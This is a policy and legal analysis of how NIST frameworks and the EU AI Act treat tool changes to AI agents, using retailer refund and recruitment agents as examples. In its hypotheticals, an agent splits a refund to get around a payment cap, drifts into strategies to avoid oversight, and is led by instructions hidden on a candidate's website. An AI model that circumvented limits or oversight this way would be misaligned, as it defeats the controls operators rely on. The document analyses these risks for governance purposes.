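One known aim of the revision is to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the AI RMF, as the White House told NIST to do in July 2025. That instruction has little to do with tools, and it concerned the framework, not the profile. If NIST applied it to the profile too, it could accidentally remove some useful actions. For example, GV-6.1-006 suggests contract clauses that let an organisation evaluate a supplier's processes, and MP-2.2-002 suggests observing how a system interacts with outside networks. Both are tagged with only one risk, "Information Integrity", which includes misinformation.

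An operator who wants to comment on the draft could check whether it describes a system as including its tools and permissions as well as the model, whether it treats a new tool, a wider credential or a removed approval step as a reason to reassess, and whether it calls for monitoring of components that contain no AI. A framework that did all three would cover the refund tool without the generous reading that AI 600-1 needs.

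### NIST's work on agents

In February 2026, NIST launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry standards and open protocols for agents, and research on agent security and identity. The initiative sets no requirements, so the retailer can't apply it to the refund tool. It could still help with tool changes in the longer run, for example if it led to a protocol requiring servers to announce every change to a tool.

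#### Incident practices

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is the most complete of the newer documents. NIST wrote it with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Version 1.0 came out in October and contains ten voluntary practices. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

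Unlike AI 600-1, the document includes tools in its definition of an AI agent, which typically consists of at least one model and scaffolding software that gives the model tools for a range of actions. By this definition, adding a tool changes the agent even if the model stays the same, so the engineer's reply that the model is unchanged would no longer be an adequate answer.

The practices deal with "SI control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take the action. Three cases involving the refund tool show how narrow this is:

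- The agent misreads the returns policy and pays 150 euros to a customer who isn't entitled to it. This is probably not a control incident, because the agent used the tool for its intended purpose.
- A customer's message tricks the agent into paying. Because an attacker directed the action, it falls outside the definition.
- The agent splits a 300-euro refund into two payments to get round the 200-euro cap, although nobody asked it to. This could be a control incident, if the amount counts as significant.

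Most wrong refunds would therefore fall outside the definition. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed fit it much better, because the models went beyond the systems they were supposed to attack.

Several of the practices are still useful when a tool changes. One is to validate the monitors that look for unexpected activity. A monitor set up for an agent that only drafts replies may not record payments, so the retailer should check before launch that it records the new tool's calls. This check is especially important because MCP leaves logging to the operator. Another practice, which applies only after an incident, is to verify and strengthen containment before the agent resumes work. The retailer could also do this before the agent starts work with a new tool, by confirming that the payment system rejects a 201-euro refund.

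As part of its broader work on incidents, NIST held a workshop in May with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the resulting report, IR 8621, in November. The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, which includes a mistaken refund. It summarizes participants' views and lists future work, including better evidence collection and clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users. Clearer responsibilities would help the retailer, whose agent depends on a model developer, an order-system supplier and a payment company.

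#### Identity and attacks

NIST has also begun a blog series on how agents identify themselves and prove what they are allowed to do. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on 27 October, is the second post in the series and is not a standard.

Identity controls would help when an agent's credentials change but its tool list doesn't. If the support agent uses an employee's login, it gains new rights whenever the employee does, possibly without anyone noticing. If the agent has its own identity, an administrator can compare its rights with the configuration baseline and withdraw the payment right without locking anyone out. But identity controls wouldn't reveal that look_up_order had been rewritten if it still used the same account.

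On 9 November, NIST (2026) published a draft of SP 2400-102 and asked for comments by 18 December. The draft classifies attacks on machine learning systems by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge and by the stage at which the attack happens, and describes ways to counter them. It has the same title as NIST's earlier taxonomy of such attacks, but focuses on agents and adds an index of attacks on them.

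Common names for attacks would make reviews easier to compare. The retailer could ask an outside tester which attacks it tried against the refund tool, and both would mean the same thing by each name. But a list of attacks doesn't tell an operator when to test again, and it doesn't cover mistakes that no attacker caused, which can cost the retailer just as much.

#### The planned overlay for agents

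The agent overlay, IR 8605D, is probably the planned NIST document that will be most useful on tool changes. It would adapt SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, to AI agents. US federal agencies already use these controls for their information systems.

SP 800-53 already has a group of controls for configuration management, and four of them correspond closely to what an operator needs:

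| Control | General purpose | What an agent overlay could specify |
|---|---|---|
| CM-2 | Keep a baseline configuration | Tools, descriptions, credentials and approval steps belong in it |
| CM-3 | Control changes to the configuration | A new or altered tool needs approval |
| CM-4 | Analyse a change's impact beforehand | The analysis includes combinations with existing tools |
| CM-8 | Keep an inventory of components | Each tool has its own entry, including remote ones |

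The right-hand column matters because CM-3 lets each organisation decide which types of changes to control. Without an overlay, agencies could differ on whether to include tool descriptions.

The overlay is still far from finished. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and lists five proposed uses, including single-agent and multi-agent systems. Only the predictive AI overlay has even an annotated outline, which NIST posted in January 2026 for a workshop. When NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS in October to fit the new wording, the agent overlays were still proposals.

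Their scope will also be limited, because the project concentrates on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. Those goals suit a browser that could leak a customer's address better than a refund tool, since an agent can misjudge a claim and pay it through a secure connection with the correct credentials. An operator will also need to test the agent's judgement.

The retailer can apply CM-2, CM-3, CM-4 and CM-8 to its agents' tools now, without waiting for the overlay, because SP 800-53 is free for any company to use.

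### A profile for agents

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has proposed an agentic profile for the AI RMF. The profile doesn't have the standing of a NIST publication, so a vendor that adopts it shouldn't claim to follow NIST's guidance on agents.

Additions to a framework can be useful for agents in general but do little about tool changes. For example, a scale of autonomy levels helps an operator decide how closely to supervise an agent, but the support agent could gain a tool for changing delivery addresses and stay at the same level because a person still approves each change. Similarly, requiring a named owner for every agent improves accountability but doesn't specify when the owner should reassess the agent. For tool changes, the important questions are whether connecting or altering a tool triggers a review and whether anyone can detect the change.

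The retailer can also write such a profile itself. NIST describes a profile as an application of the framework that reflects its user's own requirements, resources and tolerance for risk. One extra action under each function would close most of the gap:

1. Govern 1.6: the inventory entry for each agent links to its current configuration baseline.
2. Map 4.2: the retailer applies its review tiers to every tool change.
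3. Measure 2.4: software checks the hashes of tool definitions and makes test calls to tools that outsiders run.
4. Manage 4.1: a change that needs a full review takes effect only after someone approves the test results.

With these four actions in place, the refund tool would need an inventory entry, a reassessment and a test before its first payment, and the retailer would have a good chance of noticing if the payment company later rewrote the tool. The retailer could still change or ignore its own profile whenever a launch was late, so a customer or business partner that depends on these actions should put them in a contract.

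## When a tool change counts as a new system under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding, and unlike ISO/IEC 42001 it defines the kind of change that requires a new assessment, which it calls a "substantial modification". The definition depends on requirements for high-risk systems, so it doesn't cover most support agents. Nannini and colleagues classify customer service agents that process refunds as subject to the Act's transparency rules, and as high-risk only if they contribute to credit or insurance decisions. The retailer's refund tool therefore needs no new assessment under the Act, though it does need a full review under the retailer's own procedure.

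By contrast, the European Commission's web page *AI Act* lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as a high-risk use. Suppose the retailer buys an agent that reads applications for shop jobs, ranks the candidates and books interviews. The vendor is the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, and the retailer is the deployer, the company that uses it.

### The test in Article 3(23)

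Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider carries out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Under Article 3(23), a later change is a substantial modification if it meets three conditions:

1. It happens after someone has placed the system on the market or put it into service. Putting into service includes supplying a system for one's own use, so the Act also covers agents that companies build for themselves.
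2. The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
3. It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it modifies the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

The high-risk requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, logs, information for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They apply to the whole system, not only to the model.

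The second condition gives providers a lot of influence over the result. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes the scope of the initial assessment as a strategic choice, since a broad assessment leaves more room for later changes. A vendor shouldn't be able to treat every later tool as foreseen just by writing that its agent "may use further tools". Article 43(4) has a similar rule for systems that continue to learn, exempting only changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. A foreseen tool should be one whose effects the vendor has assessed, much like the changes approved in advance under the FDA's plans. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to list such predetermined changes, so the retailer can check them before connecting anything.

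The third condition is harder to apply because the Act doesn't specify how much a change must "affect" compliance. If an unplanned tool leaves the risks the same, the provider can probably just update the technical documentation. Read literally, the condition would cover any unplanned tool, since the documentation has to be up to date and doesn't mention the new tool, so it would exclude almost nothing. The Blue Guide, the Commission's non-binding guide to EU product rules, also supports the narrower reading, because its test for software changes requires a new kind of hazard or a higher level of risk.

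Schnurr suggests asking whether a new function creates or increases risks, and whether it significantly changes the system's performance, bias or robustness. The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96*. These guidelines are still planned, so for now providers have to judge each case themselves.

### New assessments and new providers

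Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the system stays with its current deployer. Under Article 43(2), providers of recruitment systems carry out this assessment themselves. So unless a market surveillance authority investigates, no outside body checks whether the provider was right to treat a new tool as a minor change.

Schnurr notes that the Blue Guide lets a provider skip tests in a new assessment on aspects that the modification doesn't affect. This helps less with agents than with most products. The description of a new booking tool, for example, enters the same context as the CVs and could affect how the agent ranks candidates, even if the tool seems unrelated to ranking. The vendor would therefore need at least some ranking tests to show that the ranking hasn't changed.

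Article 25 determines who has to do this work. A deployer or other third party becomes the provider if it:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system;
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system that remains high-risk; or
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

If the retailer makes such a change, it takes over the provider's duties, including the conformity assessment, the technical documentation and monitoring after launch. The vendor must supply the retailer with information and technical access. A recruiter who connects a new tool could make the retailer a provider without realising it.

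Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies tools, services or components for it. A paid MCP server seems to fall under this rule, but many MCP servers are probably exempt because the Act excludes suppliers who offer their tools to the public under a free and open-source licence. Schnurr finds that a third party that modifies a system has no direct duty to notify the original provider.

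### Three tool changes

The test gives quite different answers for three changes at the retailer.

| Part of the test | Recruitment agent picks a tool from its documented catalogue | Retailer adds a web search tool to the recruitment agent | Retailer connects a general assistant to its applicant database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change after market entry? | No, the agent works as supplied | Yes | Yes |
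| Unforeseen in the first assessment? | No | Yes | No such assessment exists |
| Compliance or purpose affected? | No | Compliance, very probably | Purpose, but this is disputed |
| Result | No substantial modification | Retailer probably becomes the provider | Depends on Article 25(1)(c) |

An agent that calls one documented tool instead of another is doing what the vendor designed it to do. Nannini and colleagues agree that this is not a substantial modification, provided the vendor foresaw, tested, documented and assessed the behaviour. Listing the tools' names doesn't meet that condition. For example, a vendor that tested a CV-reading tool and an email tool only separately hasn't assessed what the agent might do with both. The condition also fails if a supplier rewrites a tool, because the vendor's documentation then describes the old version.

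**Adding an unforeseen tool.** Suppose a recruiter adds web search so the agent can look up candidates. The agent could now confuse two people with the same name, which affects accuracy. It could find photographs that reveal a candidate's age or ethnicity, which raises the risk of bias. A candidate could also hide instructions to the agent on a personal website, which affects cybersecurity. Schnurr considers the changes likely to be substantial in a similar case, where a retailer adds video analysis to a system that screens applicants and also uses the system for internal promotions.

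Adding an unforeseen tool isn't always a substantial modification. A tool that converts interview times between time zones would probably need only a documentation update and a few tests. But a new assessment can't make a banned practice lawful. The Commission's page lists emotion recognition in workplaces among the banned practices, so it may be illegal for the retailer to add a video tool that infers candidates' emotions.

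**Connecting a general assistant.** The retailer gives all its staff a general assistant that the vendor doesn't sell as high-risk. An administrator then connects it to the applicant database. Schnurr points out that such assistants have no initial conformity assessment to compare the change with. The test is therefore whether the retailer has changed the assistant's intended purpose under Article 25(1)(c).

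There is a good case that connecting an agent to a database containing little except job applications changes its intended purpose, since it is hard to see what the connection is for if not recruitment. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, argues that the user of a multi-purpose system defines its intended purpose and may therefore take on a provider's obligations. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) seem to support this view. According to Arthur Cox, another law firm, the draft keeps a system in the high-risk category even if humans are involved, and it covers linked agents that together serve a high-risk purpose.

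The opposing argument starts from Article 3(12), which defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as shown in its instructions and sales materials. Connecting the assistant to a database doesn't change that intended use or those materials. Recruiters might use the assistant only to summarise CVs they still read and rank themselves, and Article 6(3) exempts some systems that perform only preparatory tasks from the high-risk category. Schnurr also warns that a low threshold for what counts as a new system could turn many deployers into providers, contrary to the Act's aim of matching duties to risk.

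This defence works only for some uses. Article 25(1)(c) would make little sense if only the original provider could change the intended purpose. The exemption for preparatory tasks also doesn't apply to systems that profile people, and comparing candidates' skills and experience looks very much like profiling. The retailer has probably become a provider if it tells staff to have the assistant compare or rank applicants, but probably not if the connection lets the assistant read only interview times. Summaries are a less clear case because omitting a qualification can determine who gets an interview.

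The retailer can avoid most of this uncertainty by designing the server to offer interview times but no applications, so the assistant has nothing to rank. This is safer than a policy against ranking, especially because the assistant might compare candidates without being asked. Schnurr considers Article 25(1)(c) poorly suited to agents whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour.

The retailer should also read the assistant's terms of use. If the vendor has clearly specified that customers must not turn the assistant into a high-risk system, Article 25(2) releases the vendor from the duty to cooperate. The retailer would then have to assess the assistant without the vendor's help, which may be impossible in practice.

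### When behaviour drifts

An agent's behaviour can also shift without anyone adding a tool. In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues divided such shifts into three kinds:

- Anticipated adaptive behaviour, such as choosing from a documented catalogue or looking up documents, is not a substantial modification if the provider assessed it.
- Continuous learning, in which the agent's weights change after deployment, may be one if the provider did not foresee and test it.
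- Emergent drift is the hardest to classify. Examples are an agent that uses tools in ways nobody anticipated, builds up memory across conversations, or develops strategies to avoid oversight.

They recommend versioned snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and policies, taken at set intervals. The provider would compare the agent's behaviour with the assessed baseline, reassess the agent if the difference passes a threshold, and follow a written procedure to decide whether Article 3(23) applies. Without snapshots, a provider can't distinguish drift from normal variation between runs. A configuration baseline already contains much of this information, but for memory it usually records only the settings, not what the agent has stored.

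Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently be placed on the EU market. They argue that a provider that can't detect when its agent leaves the assessed range can't show that it meets the requirements on logs, oversight, accuracy, robustness and monitoring. This is their reading of the Act, and no court or authority has to follow it.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events that help identify situations that may lead to a substantial modification. A high-risk agent that keeps no usable record of its tool calls would probably break this rule even if its behaviour never drifted.

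The argument is weaker for an agent with good logs that does something unexpected. Suppose the recruitment agent has the same model, tools, instructions and memory as on the day of its assessment, and then combines two tools in a way nobody tested. Arguably the system hasn't changed, and the assessment missed something it could already do. The provider would still have to correct any breach, but under its duties to monitor the system and fix faults rather than under Article 3(23). If the agent has instead built up six months of memory, its stored state has changed, and the case for a substantial modification is much stronger.

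The conclusion also depends on what "untraceable" means. It is convincing if the provider can't reconstruct what happened, but it would rule out almost every agent if the word means only that some drift might escape detection. No provider can predict everything an agent will do, and the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, not perfect foresight. Snapshots can't remove the possibility of undetected drift, since they don't capture the code behind a supplier's tool.

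Nannini and colleagues also call their conclusion the current legal position, saying the requirements are "already binding". This was premature in April and still is, because the high-risk duties for recruitment agents do not begin until December 2027.

### Whether it is still the same system

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) treats substantial modification as a legal test of whether a system remains the same over time. Under Ferrario's own criterion, a system persists if its function, its requirements for working properly, and how well it meets those requirements stay the same. Adding a web search tool might leave the recruitment agent's function unchanged but create a need for new requirements, such as checking that a web page is about the right person.

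This criterion clarifies what a reviewer should compare, but taken literally it is stricter than the Act. An update that made the rankings slightly more accurate would produce a new system under this criterion, because it would change how well the agent meets its requirements. Under Article 3(23), the same update would matter only if it was unforeseen and affected compliance or purpose.

Ferrario also points out that the Act has no test of its own for whether two copies of a system count as the same system at a given moment. This matters for agents because customers connect different tools to them. Suppose twelve employers use the same recruitment agent, and one adds web search. If its copy turns out to disadvantage older candidates, it is unclear whether that finding applies to the other eleven copies, or whether the vendor's original test results still apply to the copy with web search.

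Ferrario argues that part of the remedy is to describe intended purposes precisely enough to test them. For example, "supports recruitment" would cover almost any tool, but if the assessed purpose were "ranks applicants for shop jobs against the listed requirements, using only their application forms and CVs", web search would clearly go beyond it. The paper is conceptual and doesn't test whether this leads to better decisions. Vendors also have a commercial reason to prefer vague descriptions, which leave more room for later changes.

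A change can fall below the legal threshold and still mislead the people who use the system. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) discusses cases in which users can't explain why the same input gives a different result after an update. For example, a vendor might replace the tool that a hiring agent uses to extract employment dates from CVs. The agent's average accuracy stays the same, but a candidate who would have ranked third now ranks twelfth. Recruiters who had learned to double-check candidates with career breaks may now be checking the wrong people.

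Telling users about every update would overwhelm them, so Ferrario and Hatherley propose disclosing only updates above a threshold and giving different users different information. This threshold would be lower than the one that triggers a new assessment. For instance, the vendor could notify recruiters whenever an update moves more than 5% of test candidates on or off the shortlist. The paper offers no general method for choosing that figure.

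Small updates can also add up. If a vendor ignores any loss of accuracy below two percentage points, six tool updates that each reduce accuracy by one point could lower it by six points without triggering a review. Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether such updates together amount to a substantial modification, but acknowledges the extra burden. The wording of Article 3(23) gives this idea some support because it refers to the initial conformity assessment, not the previous version. A vendor should therefore compare each new version with the one it assessed as well as with the previous one.

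### Standards and dates

Harmonised standards are meant to make these judgements easier. Once the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. The EU has listed only one of the main standards for high-risk systems.

| Standard | Subject | Articles | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Published, and harmonised since 14 October 2026 |
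| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | In development |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logs, transparency and human oversight | 12–14 | In development |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 | In development |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | In development |

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard in July, and Digital Policy Alert gives the October date for its legal effect. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, gives the status of the others. Papers from early 2026, including one by Nannini and colleagues, still describe EN 18286 as a draft.

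EN 18286 helps with tool changes because Article 17 requires providers to have procedures for managing modifications. But following it creates no presumption that an agent with a new tool is accurate, secure or properly supervised. Until the other standards are ready, a provider has to argue these points from the Act itself. Nannini and colleagues point out that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate creates no such presumption either.

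The delay in the standards is one reason the EU postponed the high-risk duties. The Digital Omnibus on AI replaced the start date of 2 August 2026, which many older papers give. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies this law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published on 24 July. It took effect three days later, according to the National Law Review. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most of the transparency rules already apply, so if the retailer's support agent starts to deal with customers directly, those customers must be able to tell that it is an AI system.

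Tool changes made before December 2027 still matter despite the later dates. Article 111 largely exempts high-risk systems that are already in use when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Recital 177 treats such a change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. Adding web search to an exempt recruitment agent in January 2028 could therefore bring the whole agent under the high-risk rules for the first time. The agent may have no conformity assessment to compare the change with, so a dated configuration baseline from 2027 would be the best evidence of what it could do before.
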